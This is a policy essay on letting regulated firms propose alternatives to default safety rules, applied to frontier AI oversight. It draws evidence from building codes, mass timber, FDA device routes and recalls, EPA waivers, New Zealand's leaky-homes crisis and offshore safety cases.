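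To apply the rule that protection never falls, the regulator also needs a way to compare different kinds of protection. Suppose a developer wants to replace a required filter with a system that monitors users for suspicious behaviour. If the regulator cannot tell whether monitoring protects people as well as the filter does, it may have to keep requiring the filter. The standard would then become the kind of outdated prescriptive rule that supporters of safety cases want to avoid.

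ARI's main answer is to keep revising the standards and place the burden of uncertainty on the developer. The developer would have to explain why its tests are sufficient, and work would stop while a safeguard's adequacy is in dispute. Developers would also report every quarter on how far they had automated their own research, so that the regulator could see whether progress was about to get ahead of the review cycle. These answers are sensible, but they rely on officials being willing to stop a valuable product because of a doubt they cannot quantify. The emergency power helps less, because a court would want substantial evidence of imminent harm, and a regulator that cannot measure the risk would lack that evidence.

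### Paying the verifier

A verifier that depends on developers for work has a reason to go easy on them. Anthropic's October draft would have forbidden payments that depended on the result of an evaluation, but a verifier might still expect to lose next year's contract if it wrote a harsh report.

ARI proposes that developers pay into a regulator-run fund, which would pay the verifiers. Verifiers would rotate between developers, and rules would restrict staff from moving between verifiers and developers. The regulator would investigate large differences between two examinations of the same developer. Verifiers would lose their protection from lawsuits as the government came to rely on them.

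An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that changes like these can work (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013). Factories there normally chose and paid their own environmental auditors, who systematically reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was typically higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, and had others repeat some of their measurements. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories reduced their pollution.

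The regulator would find it harder to identify a dishonest report about AI risk than one about factory smoke. Someone can measure the smoke again, but two careful AI verifiers could disagree about the risk of a catastrophe. ARI's proposed limit on how much of a verifier's revenue may come from one developer would also be weak in a small market. If only five developers needed verifiers, a verifier with no other business would get at least 20% of its revenue from one of them, even if it worked for all five.

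## Do approved alternatives become common practice?

American builders, medical device makers and factory owners have proposed their own measures to regulators for decades. Some approved measures are now standard across an industry, while others were never used beyond the site where a company first tried them. This history is the best available evidence on whether competitors would adopt one AI developer's safeguard.

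### Why nobody may want to go first

Suppose five builders could all use a new kind of fire door, and winning approval for it costs 10. The builder that applies would gain 8 from using the door, and each of the other four would gain 5 by copying it once the approval was public. Together they would gain 28, which is 18 more than the approval costs. But the builder that applied would lose 2, so none of them would apply.

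A more generous regulator may not solve this. If it eased the terms so that every builder gained 4 more, the applicant would gain 12 and come out 2 ahead, but a builder that waited for someone else to apply would gain 9 and pay nothing. In *The Economics of Tailored Regulation and the Implications for Project XL*, Krupnick, Boyd and colleagues model two competing firms and similarly find that when firms can copy the terms of an approval for free, it may be impossible to attract an applicant "no matter how attractive the terms".

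They compare this to product development, where patents stop rivals from copying an invention too soon. Suppose only the applicant could use the door for several years, and it won enough customers from its rivals to gain 12. It would apply, but the other four builders would have to do without the door, and the total benefit would fall from 28 to at most 12.

The applicant could instead sell licences. If it charged each rival 3, it would earn 12 on top of its own 8, and each rival would still gain 2. But a builder that wants to stay ahead may refuse to sell, leaving the people in its rivals' buildings with worse doors.

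The five builders could also split the cost through a trade association, paying 2 each. A large enough builder could pay alone. If the applicant merged with one of the others, for example, the combined firm would gain 13 and would apply without help.

### Why some towns accepted new building methods sooner

American towns have long decided for themselves which building methods to allow, so in 1970 a method could be legal in one town and illegal in the next. Oster and Quigley (1977), in *Regulatory Barriers to the Diffusion of Innovation*, used these differences to study what made local authorities accept new methods. They examined which jurisdictions allowed each of four housebuilding innovations in 1970, and since when. They tested whether the characteristics of local building firms, labour unions, building officials and housing demand could explain the differences.

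The education of the chief building official, the extent of unionisation, and the relative size of the area's housebuilding firms all affected how the innovations spread. An educated official may find it easier to judge unfamiliar evidence, and a union may oppose a method that saves labour. Firm size may matter because the first builder to use a new method pays for an approval that others can then use. A builder with half of the local market would still keep much of the benefit, while a small builder would lose most of it to competitors.

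The study compares places at a single date, so it cannot rule out that towns with educated officials were more open to new methods for other reasons. It also covers only what codes permitted, and builders do not always use permitted methods. *Building Codes and Housing* warns that cost-saving methods can also fail to spread because builders lack information or skills, are slow to change, or expect buyers to object. *Innovation in residential construction*, an article from the same period as Oster and Quigley's, found that housebuilders adopted innovations about as quickly as other industries did, and attributed delays more to union resistance than to regulation. Getting approval therefore seems to have been one of several obstacles, and removing it would not have brought every good method into common use.

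Many building officials now rely on evaluation reports, which reduce the differences between towns. Ellis (2018), in *Construction referees*, compares officials who each judge a new product alone to referees who each have to write their own rules during the match. With a shared report, a manufacturer can make its case once and show the result to officials everywhere. If persuading each of 100 cities cost $20,000, for example, a manufacturer could spend $2 million before it had a national market. Ellis has an interest in this system, because he works for a manufacturer of building products and sits on the board of ICC Evaluation Service, but manufacturers do save money wherever officials accept the reports.

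An ICC Evaluation Service report covers one manufacturer's product. A rival cannot use the report but can apply under the same published criteria, so the standard for judging a product spreads while each manufacturer must still prove that its own version works. The company that first proposes a composite door may have to help draft the criteria and wait for a public hearing, while the second only has to test its own door. STRUCTURE magazine also describes a quicker procedure for new criteria that have a precedent in existing ones. The criteria are only for ICC Evaluation Service's own use, so they do not automatically help a manufacturer that prefers a competing evaluator.

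The system suits products that have a manufacturer. Nobody owns the idea of building a house from straw bales, so a company that paid to test them would also be helping its competitors. A building official writing for Green Building Advisor explains that where no test listing existed, the cheapest option was to hire an engineer to design the particular house and take on much of the liability. Because that design covered only one house, the next builder would have to hire an engineer too.

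### Tall timber buildings

Light-gauge steel framing and insulated concrete forms, two of the materials in the Green Building Advisor article, began as alternatives that officials approved case by case and later entered the residential code as ordinary materials. In the official's view, the individual approvals acted as a test of how the materials performed in real buildings.

Tall timber buildings took the same path more recently, and their history shows how much work it takes to turn an approval into a rule. Builders make them from thick panels and beams of layered wood, called mass timber. The International Building Code limited their height, so anyone who wanted to build higher had to use its clause on alternatives.

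In late 2015 the American Wood Council, a trade association, asked the International Code Council to study the matter. The Council formed a committee and in early 2016 appointed code officials, fire officials and other interested parties to it, according to STRUCTURE magazine's *Historic Action by ICC Follows Ad Hoc Committee Recommendations*. The committee decided that it needed new evidence, rather than simply turning earlier approvals into a rule. The magazine's *Groundbreaking* describes five large-scale fire tests that simulated the proposed types of building.

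The committee submitted 14 proposals in January 2018. Critics at the hearings that April said that the changes went too far and lacked technical support for many of the concepts. In a reply published by the International Code Council (2018), the committee pointed to its analysis of existing codes and the results of numerous fire tests. By January 2019 the Council had approved all 14 proposals, as Fabris (2019) reported in *Tall mass timber code changes receive final approval*. They created three new types of construction in the 2021 code:

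| Type | Maximum height | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| IV-A | 18 storeys | Gypsum board covers all the timber |
| IV-B | 12 storeys | Limited areas of wall and ceiling may show bare timber |
| IV-C | 9 storeys | The timber may be bare but must resist fire for two hours |

Koch, Hunter and Amini describe this as the first time an American model code recognised tall mass timber buildings, after nearly five years of work. Where a state or city has adopted the new provisions, a developer who stays within the limits no longer has to argue that timber can be as safe as steel or concrete. A taller building, such as the 25-storey Ascent tower in Milwaukee, still needs an individual approval.

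Mass timber has become more common. In early 2022, according to BNP Media's *2021 IBC*, the United States had more than 1,300 mass timber projects built, under construction or in design. More than 160 of them exceeded the limits in the 2018 code. By the end of September 2025, WoodWorks (2026), an industry organisation, counted 2,598 that were complete or in design. Most of these buildings are probably too low to have needed the new categories. Very tall ones are still rare. BuildingGreen cites a count of only 84 timber buildings of eight or more storeys completed worldwide since 2009, including some that also use steel or concrete.

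It is also unclear how much of the growth the code change caused. Hudson (2018), an industry researcher, argues in *Building Codes and Market Change* that builders normally adopt a better practice before the code does. Timber partly fits this pattern, since well over a thousand projects existed or were in design soon after the 2021 code appeared. In that case, a new rule may mainly help cautious builders who would never have asked for an exception.

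The first proposer's problem did not stop the change, partly because the American Wood Council represents an industry that sells timber to every builder who uses the new rules. A single developer planning one tower would have had little reason to spend five years changing the code for everyone else.

### Medical devices

American device regulation can turn an approval into a general rule much faster. The FDA has three main ways of letting a new device onto the market:

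- Premarket approval is for the riskiest devices, such as replacement heart valves. The maker has to show with its own evidence, usually including clinical trials, that the device is safe and effective.
- The 510(k) route, named after a section of the law, is for a device that is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, which regulators call the predicate. It is the most common of the three, according to *Regulatory approval of new medical devices*.
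- The De Novo route is for a new type of device that has no predicate but poses only a low or moderate risk.

For example, the maker of the first program that looks for strokes in brain scans has no predicate, so it sends the FDA a De Novo request that lists the risks and proposes a safeguard against each. To reduce the risk of missed strokes, it might propose testing the program on scans from several hospitals. To stop doctors from relying on the program too much, it might propose a label stating that a doctor must still read every scan.

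If the FDA agrees that safeguards like these are enough, it authorises the program and creates a new category for that type of device. The safeguards, with any changes the FDA thinks necessary, become "special controls" that every later device in the category must meet. A second company can then take the 510(k) route, using the first program as its predicate and showing that its own program is equivalent and satisfies the special controls.

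The FDA therefore codifies the safeguards in the same decision that approves the device, and publishes them for competitors to read. The special controls usually leave some room for different designs. A rule might require a test of accuracy on scans from several hospitals without specifying how the program should find a stroke. The 510(k) route can also pass a weakness from one device to the next, as device recalls have shown.

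The first company has to find out what the FDA will accept, and later companies can look it up. *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), by Ariel Stern, then at Harvard Business School, gives the best estimate of the delay from going first. It uses 30 years of FDA data on the riskiest devices and finds that the first device of its kind spent 34% longer (7.2 months) in premarket approval than the next company's. Earlier studies of drugs had instead found an advantage for products that came early.

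Fierce Biotech's *Study* reports Stern's estimate that the delay costs $6.7 million, on top of an average of $94 million to bring such a device to market. Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs and Opportunities of Medical Tech Regulation* reports that the delay uses up 16 to 21% of the time a pioneer can expect to have the market to itself. The delay seems especially hard on small companies, since private companies with revenues below $500 million made 14% of the follow-on devices but only 7% of the truly new ones.

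Stern found that approval times had little to do with how novel the technology was. Much of the delay may come from uncertainty about what evidence the FDA wants, and Stern suggests that publishing guidance sooner would help. If new science had caused the delay, the agency could have done little about it except hire more scientists.

These figures cover only devices that need premarket approval, so they do not measure how long a De Novo applicant waits compared with its followers. The gap could be wider for De Novo devices, because followers can use the simpler 510(k) route, or narrower, because the devices are less dangerous and need less evidence.

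Lower approval costs do seem to encourage new devices. Rogers (2023), in *Regulating the Innovators*, compared types of device for which the FDA had relaxed its requirements with types for which it had not. The quantity and quality of new technologies rose in the relaxed types, most of all among small and inexperienced firms. However, relaxing the requirements made approval easier for both pioneers and followers, so the study does not show that companies innovate more when others can reuse their approvals.

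### Permission to try new pollution controls

In 1977 Congress amended the Clean Air Act and the Clean Water Act to create innovation waivers, which let a company propose a new way to meet a pollution limit and gave it extra time to comply while it developed the method. The company had to show that its method was likely to cut pollution further than the standard required, or to cut it as much at lower cost.

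Hardly anyone used the waivers in the Clean Air Act. According to a January 1980 survey reported in *Using Regulation to Change the Market for Innovation* (Ashford, Ayers and Stone, 1985), the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had received five applications for new plants and approved none. It had received about 18 for existing plants and approved one.

Part of the problem was the wording of the law. For a new plant, the law required that the technology not yet be "adequately demonstrated", but also that the EPA find that it "will operate effectively". A company therefore needed enough evidence to show that its technology would work, but not so much that the technology counted as adequately demonstrated. The EPA issued no guidelines on how much evidence that was.

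The deadlines were also short for untested technology. An owner of an existing plant had at most five years, with no grace period if the technology failed. The EPA had put its enforcement office in charge of the waivers. Staff there feared a flood of applications from companies that only wanted to delay paying for pollution controls. They interpreted the waivers narrowly and did not advertise them.

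One applicant, the owner of the Homer City power station in Pennsylvania, proposed in November 1977 to remove sulphur from coal before burning it, with a more sophisticated cleaning system than anyone had used at that scale. The EPA took several years just to decide whether the system counted as innovative. After the EPA approved the waiver, the plant cut its sulphur dioxide emissions from more than 3 pounds per million British thermal units of heat to 1.4, but missed the limit of 1.2. The EPA decided not to fine the owner, who had tried in good faith.

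Ashford and colleagues approve of this leniency, since few companies will risk trying a new technology if they expect a fine for narrowly missing the target. But it also lets an applicant fall short of the default rule and keep operating, so a regulator has to monitor the applicant's progress closely.

The Clean Water Act was more explicit about spread, requiring an applicant to show that its technology had the potential for use across its industry. The EPA interpreted this to mean that at least two facilities could use it. Both could belong to the applicant, so a company could pass the test even if no competitor ever adopted the technology. Ashford and colleagues argue that a regulator who wants a technology to spread must make its commercial availability a condition of the waiver.

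### Project XL

The EPA tried again in 1995 with Project XL, which let companies, cities and other organisations ask for relief from particular rules if they promised better environmental results than the rules would achieve. The EPA wanted to use the successful experiments to improve its general rules, and made "transferability" one of the eight criteria for choosing projects (EPA, *Project XL*, 1999).

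The scheme's first agreements took two years or longer to negotiate, and 14 were in place by August 1999. After the EPA simplified the process, the number rose to 48 by November 2000 and 51 by December 2001, according to the EPA's *Project XL*. In January 2003 the EPA stopped accepting new proposals.

Allen Blackman and Janice Mazurek surveyed 11 projects for *The Cost of Developing Site-Specific Environmental Regulations* (1999) and found that putting an agreement in place cost more than $450,000 per firm on average. Krupnick and colleagues, whose research included this survey, split the total into $350,000 for the company and $110,000 for the EPA's regional office. About half of the cost came from dealing with the regional offices and getting final approval from headquarters. Negotiations with local residents and other interested groups, which many critics had expected to be the most expensive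 part, accounted for only about a fifth.

The most ambitious proposals cost the most. Every facility in the more expensive half of the sample wanted either an agreement covering several sites or freedom to change its processes without a new air permit each time. Nearly all the participants were large companies, which could afford the process and had more to gain. Intel, for example, accepted a cap on the total emissions of its Arizona chip factory, and in return no longer needed 30 to 50 permit reviews a year. It avoided production delays worth millions of dollars, so it had good reason to go first whether or not anyone copied it.

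EPA's *2000 Comprehensive Report* (2000) identified more than 70 innovations in the projects but named only two as examples that had already gone beyond the original experiment or soon would:

- Five companies, including Intel, had tested plant-wide caps on emissions. The EPA expected to publish a rule that would make such caps generally available within six months, and did so at the end of 2002.
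- A programme that removes lead paint from homes in Boston had asked to put the debris in ordinary landfills, which was cheaper than treating it as hazardous waste. The EPA adopted this as a national policy in the summer of 2000.

A third measure took longer. In September 1999 the EPA let three New England universities manage hazardous waste from their laboratories under rules of their own. More than nine years later, in December 2008, EPA's *Standards Applicable to Generators of Hazardous Waste* (2008) made a similar option available to academic laboratories generally. Laboratories could choose whether to use it, and in states that run their own hazardous waste programmes it applied only if the state adopted it. The option cannot be credited to Project XL alone, because the EPA had also learned from a separate project with the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, according to EPA's *Managing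 Hazardous Waste Academic Laboratories Rulemaking*.

At least three measures from the 51 agreements therefore became general rules or policies. The number may be higher, because some projects could have influenced later rules without anyone recording it. But the scheme did not transform environmental regulation. Government Executive's *EPA Reforms Fail to Impress* (1997) reports that a panel of the National Academy of Public Administration found the EPA's reforms had "yet to change the basic programs or attitudes of the agency".

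Krupnick and colleagues add that wider access to the agreements could have reduced an industry's total profits, even as prices fell. An inefficient factory that got the same relief as an efficient competitor, without paying for the negotiations, might have used the savings to take customers from that competitor. They still think the gains to customers could outweigh this loss, and suggest that regulators decide industry by industry how freely to extend an agreement.

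### Where measures spread and where they did not

| Case | What competitors could see | Who could reuse the approval | Route to a general rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluated building products | Criteria and reports | The same manufacturer in other towns; rivals could reuse the criteria | Regular code revisions | Officials across the country accept the reports |
| Tall timber before 2021 | Finished buildings and local approvals | Nobody automatically | A special committee, then a code revision | Three new types of construction |
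| De Novo devices | The special controls | Later makers, through the 510(k) route | Part of the approval itself | The controls bind every later device of that type |
| Clean Air Act waivers | Little guidance on what would qualify | Only the applicant | None built in | One approval out of about 23 applications by January 1980 |
| Project XL | Agreements and progress reports | Only the applicant | A separate rule or policy for each measure | At least three general rules or policies |

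The EPA published detailed reports on what each Project XL participant was doing, but this was not enough for the alternatives to spread, because a competitor still had to negotiate its own agreement or wait for a new rule. Evaluated building products and De Novo devices spread more easily because a later company could rely on part of what the regulator had already decided. Tall timber is an exception. Each early tower needed its own approval, but a well-organised industry then turned its attention to the building code itself.

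These cases differ in too many ways to show how much each feature of the regulations contributed. Whether a company profits when others adopt its alternative may matter as much as any of those features. A door manufacturer makes money by selling its door to others, while a factory that finds a cleaner way to run its own production line earns nothing when a competitor does the same, and may lose an advantage. Ashford and colleagues propose making the technology commercially available, which would turn some of those factories into sellers.

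A general rule can spread a safety measure even when companies don't want to share or copy it. In 1978 the American workplace safety regulator issued a strict limit on cotton dust, which damages textile workers' lungs. After court challenges, the compliance date moved to 1984. Ashford and colleagues conclude that the rule sped up the whole industry's modernisation and probably prompted it. The mills replaced old looms and manual cleaning with equipment that produced more cloth and less dust. Most of that technology dated from the 1960s, so the mills could have bought it years earlier without anyone's approval.

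## Are the approved measures as safe as the rules they replace?

When many developers adopt the same approved measure, any fault in it affects all of them. To test whether such measures protect people as well as the default rule, researchers would ideally compare how often similar buildings or devices fail under the rule and under an approved alternative. Such comparisons are rare, and most of the evidence comes from a housing disaster in New Zealand, American records of device recalls, and a few studies of firms that had to write pollution or safety plans.

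### New Zealand's leaky homes

In February 2002, New Zealand's building regulator asked a panel of three to find out why so many new homes were leaking and rotting. Hunn, Bond and Kernohan (2002), in *Report of the Overview Group on the Weathertightness of Buildings*, traced much of the trouble to wall cladding that officials had approved without good evidence that it kept out rain.

The country had recently changed its whole system of building control. Until the 1990s, builders had to follow prescriptive local bylaws, and 19 government departments administered other building rules under more than 30 Acts. A performance-based code replaced these on 1 January 1993. According to Layton's *Regulating the Building Industry*, the purpose was economic, as the government hoped to make the building sector more innovative and efficient.

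Under the new code, a builder could follow an "Acceptable Solution", an official method that every local council had to accept, or propose an "Alternative Solution". The council, or a private certifier hired by the owner instead, then had to be "satisfied on reasonable grounds" that the alternative would perform as the code required. This was a form of alternative compliance, but officials judged a proposal against the code's aims and did not have to compare it with the official method.

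The new cladding was a continuous outer skin of flat panels or plaster that relied on sealed joints to keep water out. By 2002 about 41% of new homes had it. Builders of older walls assumed that some rain would get in and gave it a way to drain or dry. When the joints in the new cladding opened, water stayed inside the wall. The panel saw timber frames that had largely rotted within two years of construction.

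The code required walls to keep out water that could cause "undue dampness", but did not define how much dampness was undue. The official documents mentioned a standard laboratory test for leaks, but most officials relied on certificates from BRANZ, the country's building research association. BRANZ had appraised about 26 cladding systems, and the panel knew of no specific tests of whether they kept out the weather. In its recent certificates, BRANZ stated that a product would "meet, or contribute to meeting" the code if it was designed, installed and maintained correctly. Cladding can contribute to keeping a wall dry even if the wall still leaks at every window, so this wording guaranteed very little.

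Manufacturers could also take a stricter route and ask the national regulator to accredit a product. Councils had to accept accredited products and had legal protection if they failed. By 2002 the regulator had accredited 11 products, none of them cladding. Several cladding manufacturers had applied but sent too little evidence, and they gave up when the regulator asked for more. They had no commercial reason to continue, because councils already accepted the BRANZ certificates.

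The law also did not require anyone to inspect the walls during construction, and councils told the panel that builders would not pay the fees for more inspections. Some councils judged their staff by how many building consents they issued and how quickly. The panel concluded that it had become too easy to get alternative cladding approved, although designers had complained that officials made it too hard to get alternatives approved.

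Estimates of the damage grew as owners opened up their walls. In 2002 the panel suggested that repairing apartments built in the previous decade would cost NZ$120 million to NZ$240 million, but said this was very uncertain. PricewaterhouseCoopers later estimated that about 42,000 homes were affected. *Weathertight buildings* (Zuccollo and Hensen, 2012) cites the firm's estimate of the total liability, NZ$11.3 billion, and notes that many people see the episode as a textbook example of how not to introduce performance-based regulation.

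### Other explanations for the leaks

The official recipe was poor too. According to Hunn and colleagues, it barely covered modern cladding, and it allowed builders to waterproof joints with sealant, a practice that caused many of the leaks the researchers saw. They had no separate leak figures for homes that followed the recipe and homes that used an alternative, so the episode is not evidence that approved alternatives were worse than the default rule. The recipe's flaws do show that a default can be too weak to serve as a useful comparison.

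The failures were concentrated in unfamiliar designs. They were common in one-off luxury homes and apartment blocks with flat plaster walls, complicated roofs and no eaves. Large housebuilders that reused tested house plans generally avoided them.

Untreated timber made the damage much worse, though it did not cause the leaks. Builders had largely switched to framing timber without preservatives, which rots quickly once wet. This explains much of the repair bill.

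Private certifiers may also be to blame. In *Performance-Based Regulation and Regulatory Regimes*, May (2004) argues that they were poorly trained and that developers could shop around, first for a lenient council area and then for a certifier, which produced a race to the bottom. But Hunn and colleagues heard much the same complaints about councils as about certifiers. Leaving all approvals to councils would probably have reduced the shopping around without giving anyone better evidence about the cladding.

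The law also made it easy for developers to escape liability. Hunn and colleagues found many who liquidated their company as soon as a project was finished, so buyers had nobody to sue. Owners could still sue the council for negligence, which should have made councils careful. But the councils' lawyers advised that a product certificate was probably enough to justify an approval, so the risk of being sued encouraged councils to collect certificates.

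May doubts that the old prescriptive system would have prevented the leaks, since similar cladding failed in Vancouver and parts of the United States under more prescriptive codes, but he thinks that under that system New Zealand would very likely have noticed the problem and dealt with it before it became a crisis. Vancouver's record does not support this very well. Hunn and colleagues cite reports that more than half of 800 apartment complexes built there between 1980 and 1995 leaked, affecting about 50,000 homes, and that the builders' warranty scheme collapsed. At the reported repair cost of C$35,000 to C$40,000 per home, the total would have been around C$2 billion.

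Performance-based approval was probably one of several causes of the leaks. Some leaks would have occurred anyway, but councils could have prevented many of them by requiring a test before accepting new cladding.

New Zealand kept its performance-based approach, which both official inquiries supported, though the regime that replaced the old one in 2004 was more conservative, according to *Enhancing Performance-Based Regulation*. Hunn and colleagues had recommended more detailed official recipes, proper procedures for approving alternatives, and keeping sealed cladding out of the recipes for high-risk sites until research showed what worked. The reforms did not end the leaks. BRANZ (2020) reported that several recent studies had found them in houses less than ten years old, and attributed part of the problem to the way the industry operates.

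A New Zealand bill that passed its first reading in July 2026 would also change liability, making each party pay only for its own share of a building defect (New Zealand Government, *Landmark bill to improve the building system and boost growth*, 2026). Councils have often had to pay for other people's mistakes because the developer had gone out of business. The bill would also require warranties for most new homes and insurance for designers and engineers. Councils might then approve unfamiliar designs more readily, and safety would depend more on warranty providers noticing bad ones.

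### Recalls of medical devices

American medical device regulation has produced far more data, mainly on two routes to market. The 510(k) route relies on a device's equivalence to an existing one (the predicate), while premarket approval normally requires clinical evidence.

An influential 2011 study by Diana Zuckerman and colleagues seemed to show that the 510(k) route was dangerous. It examined 113 recalls from 2005 to 2009, all for faults that could cause death or serious health problems. Devices that had come through the 510(k) route accounted for 80 of them, or 71%, according to the review *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States*.

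This figure is a poor guide to the risk of any one device, because many more devices go through the 510(k) route. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices Undergoing US Food and Drug Administration* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021) counted every device that entered the market by either route from 2008 to 2017 and followed them until the end of 2019.

| Route | Devices | Devices with any recall | Devices with a recall of the most serious class |
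|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | 28,246 | 3,012 (10.7%) | 216 (0.8%) |
| Premarket approval | 310 | 84 (27.1%) | 16 (5.2%) |

Of the devices with the most serious class of recall, 93% had come through the 510(k) route. But after accounting for time on the market, Dubin and colleagues estimated that devices with premarket approval had 7.3 times the rate of the most serious recalls that 510(k) devices had, and 2.7 times the rate of all recalls.

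The comparison also doesn't show that clinical evidence makes devices more dangerous, because the two routes handle different products. Premarket approval covers products such as implanted pacemakers, while the 510(k) route covers powered wheelchairs. A faulty pacemaker can kill, and the FDA watches such devices more closely after approval, so it is more likely to discover their faults. A fair comparison would require sending similar pacemakers through both routes.

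Even within one route, recall rates vary widely by type of device. In Dubin and colleagues' data, companies recalled about 16% of radiology devices but under 3% of devices for physical medicine. In *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices Cleared Through the FDA 510(k)*, Dhawan, Boric and colleagues (2026) found that companies recalled 6.2% of 3,194 plastic surgery devices.

The results also depend on what counts as a device. After premarket approval, a maker can ask the FDA to accept changes through a supplement to the original application. Dubin and colleagues counted only original applications, as the FDA does. An earlier study counted nearly 6,000 devices with premarket approval over nine years and found a serious recall rate below 0.5%. Dubin and colleagues suspect it got these figures by counting supplements as devices.

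Those supplements matter for any regime that lets firms propose changes to something already approved. *Risk of Recall Associated With Modifications to High-risk Medical Devices* followed 373 devices that had 10,766 supplements, or about 29 each. Devices with more supplements had more recalls. The changes may have introduced faults. But popular devices that stay on the market for a long time tend to have more of both, and some supplements may have been attempts to fix a fault.

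Recalls are also an imperfect measure of harm. A company may recall a device to correct its label, and a device that injures patients won't be recalled if no one notices the pattern.

### Devices that copy a faulty predecessor

A predicate may itself have reached the market by comparison with an older device, so small losses of safety could add up. Suppose the usual tests cannot detect a 5% increase in how often a device fails, and each new version fails 5% more often than its predicate. Every version would pass as equivalent, but the tenth would fail 63% more often than the original.

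The best-known chain of equivalence findings led to DePuy's ASR XL, an artificial hip with a metal ball in a metal socket. DePuy recalled it in 2010 because too many patients needed a second operation. Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (2013) traced its ancestry through 95 earlier devices over more than five decades. Some early metal-on-metal hips among them had gone out of use because they failed too often. The FDA had cleared the ASR XL without requiring a clinical trial, so patients were the first to try its combination of parts. One case cannot establish how often such chains go wrong, but it shows that they can lead to a product nobody has tested as a whole.

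Surgical mesh, which surgeons use to repair hernias and support weakened tissue, has a similar history. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* looked for the public evidence behind 11 meshes that each had more than 100 descendants. Two were older than the 1976 device law, so the FDA's website held no safety information about them. Summaries for six others were missing. The remaining three summaries mentioned laboratory tests without giving the results and contained no clinical data. The FDA may have seen more than it published, but a competitor or surgeon could not have checked whether the original mesh was a sound basis for comparison.

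Two studies from 2023 looked for the same pattern in larger samples. Kadakia and colleagues compared predicates that had undergone the most serious class of recall with similar predicates that had not, and found that the recalled ones were 6.4 times as likely to have a descendant with a serious recall. Everhart and colleagues studied more than 35,000 devices and also linked recalls to problems with the predicates.

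Neither study proves that the new devices inherited a fault. Two infusion pumps with different designs might both be recalled because pumping drugs into a vein is risky. A maker may also choose a recalled device as its predicate because its new device fixes the fault. Still, a regulator could reasonably require any applicant who relies on a recalled predicate to explain what went wrong and how the new device avoids it.

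### Medical devices that use AI

Makers have recalled fairly few AI-enabled devices. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) found that 60 of 950 such devices, or 6.3%, had at least one recall. Of 182 recall events, 43% came within a year of FDA clearance, about twice the share for 510(k) devices in general. Most of the recalls involved wrong diagnoses or measurements. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices whose makers had reported no clinical validation.

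The most recent study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), found a similar gap. It followed 903 devices until August 2024, by which time 43 had been recalled. The recall rate was 2.6% for devices with a clinical study (13 of 505) and 7.8% for those without one (17 of 218).

The difference shrinks after adjusting for other features. Ren and colleagues estimated that a typical radiology device with no reported safety problems had a 3.7% chance of being recalled within a year if it had a clinical study (plausible range about 1% to 13%) and a 4.9% chance if it didn't (about 2% to 17%). These ranges overlap so much that the results are compatible with clinical studies making no difference.

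Hardware was a stronger predictor of recalls. Companies recalled 12.1% of products that combined software with a physical device, but only 2.1% of standalone software. Some of these recalls may have had nothing to do with AI, since a scanner can overheat regardless of its software. Companies that pay for clinical studies may also be more careful in other ways.

Neither study compares AI devices with the older methods doctors would otherwise use, so a low recall rate does not show that patients are better off. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* argues that the 510(k) route lets gaps in evidence pass from one AI device to the next. For example, a program that finds more strokes than the earlier device it was compared with for clearance might still not save lives if doctors would have treated those strokes anyway.

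Lee and colleagues suggest that clearances could expire unless the maker supplies further evidence. This would suit products whose faults tend to appear early. Patients would get access while the evidence was incomplete, but the maker would have to keep collecting it.

### Pollution plans

Rules that leave the choice of measures to firms have a better record on factory pollution. In *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007), the economist Lori Bennear studied 14 American states that required factories to plan how to reduce toxic chemicals. She used annual records from about 31,000 factories nationwide to compare those under these laws with those elsewhere. The laws reduced toxic releases by nearly 30%, but the effect lasted only about six years.

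Bennear's comparison is much stronger than most of the device studies, because it follows the same factories over time and includes similar factories that did not have to plan. But the factories reported their own releases, and a pound of a mild chemical counted as much as a pound of a deadly one. States that passed planning laws may also have pressured polluters in other ways.

The effect may have faded because managers made the easiest improvements first, such as fixing a leaking solvent tank, which a factory can do only once. Planning may also have become a paperwork exercise after a few years. In either case, a regulator should not assume a plan that worked in its first year will keep producing improvements.

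The laws mostly gave officials no power to reject the measures in a plan, so the results do not show whether advance approval would have helped.

### Offshore safety cases

Britain's offshore oil industry provides a more direct test of plan approval. In July 1988, explosions and fire on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea killed 167 people. A public inquiry under Lord Cullen recommended safety cases, and regulations in 1992 prohibited companies from operating an offshore installation unless the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, had accepted its safety case.

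Reported leaks of oil and gas fell substantially over the following decades, and Britain has not had another offshore explosion on the scale of Piper Alpha. But Britain made other changes around the time it introduced safety cases. The government moved responsibility for offshore safety from the Department of Energy, which also promoted oil production, to the Health and Safety Executive. A prescriptive rule from 1989 required emergency shut-off valves on pipelines. Companies would probably have spent more on safety after the disaster under any regulations.

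The lack of a second disaster is weak evidence by itself that safety cases work. Suppose that without them, an explosion like Piper Alpha would happen once every 50 years on average. Even if safety cases achieved nothing, there would be about an even chance of no such explosion in the 33 years from 1993 to 2026.

Supporters also point to the United States, which relied more on prescriptive rules. The presidential commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster reported that between 2004 and 2009, offshore workers in American waters died at more than four times the European rate per hour worked. But European countries did not all regulate in the same way, and the figure includes deaths from falls and lifting accidents, which a safety case about explosions would do little to prevent.

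Reviews of safety cases have found hardly any better evidence. In 2011 Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, reviewed their use across industries and found that both supporters and critics relied mostly on opinion and argument, with few careful comparisons with other methods. The offshore record is encouraging and gives no sign that safety cases made platforms more dangerous, but their effect can't be separated from that of everything else that changed after 1988.

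### Measurable results and quick feedback

Under New Zealand's building code, the same officials applied the same Act to many kinds of risk, so the results for each can be compared. For structural strength, they had detailed recipes and specific criteria for judging alternatives, and Hunn and colleagues heard that officials concentrated their checks there. For moisture, officials had to decide what was "undue". Hunn and colleagues reported good results for fire protection and energy efficiency but did not measure them. This suggests that the lack of a clear test for judging alternatives did more damage than the freedom to propose them.

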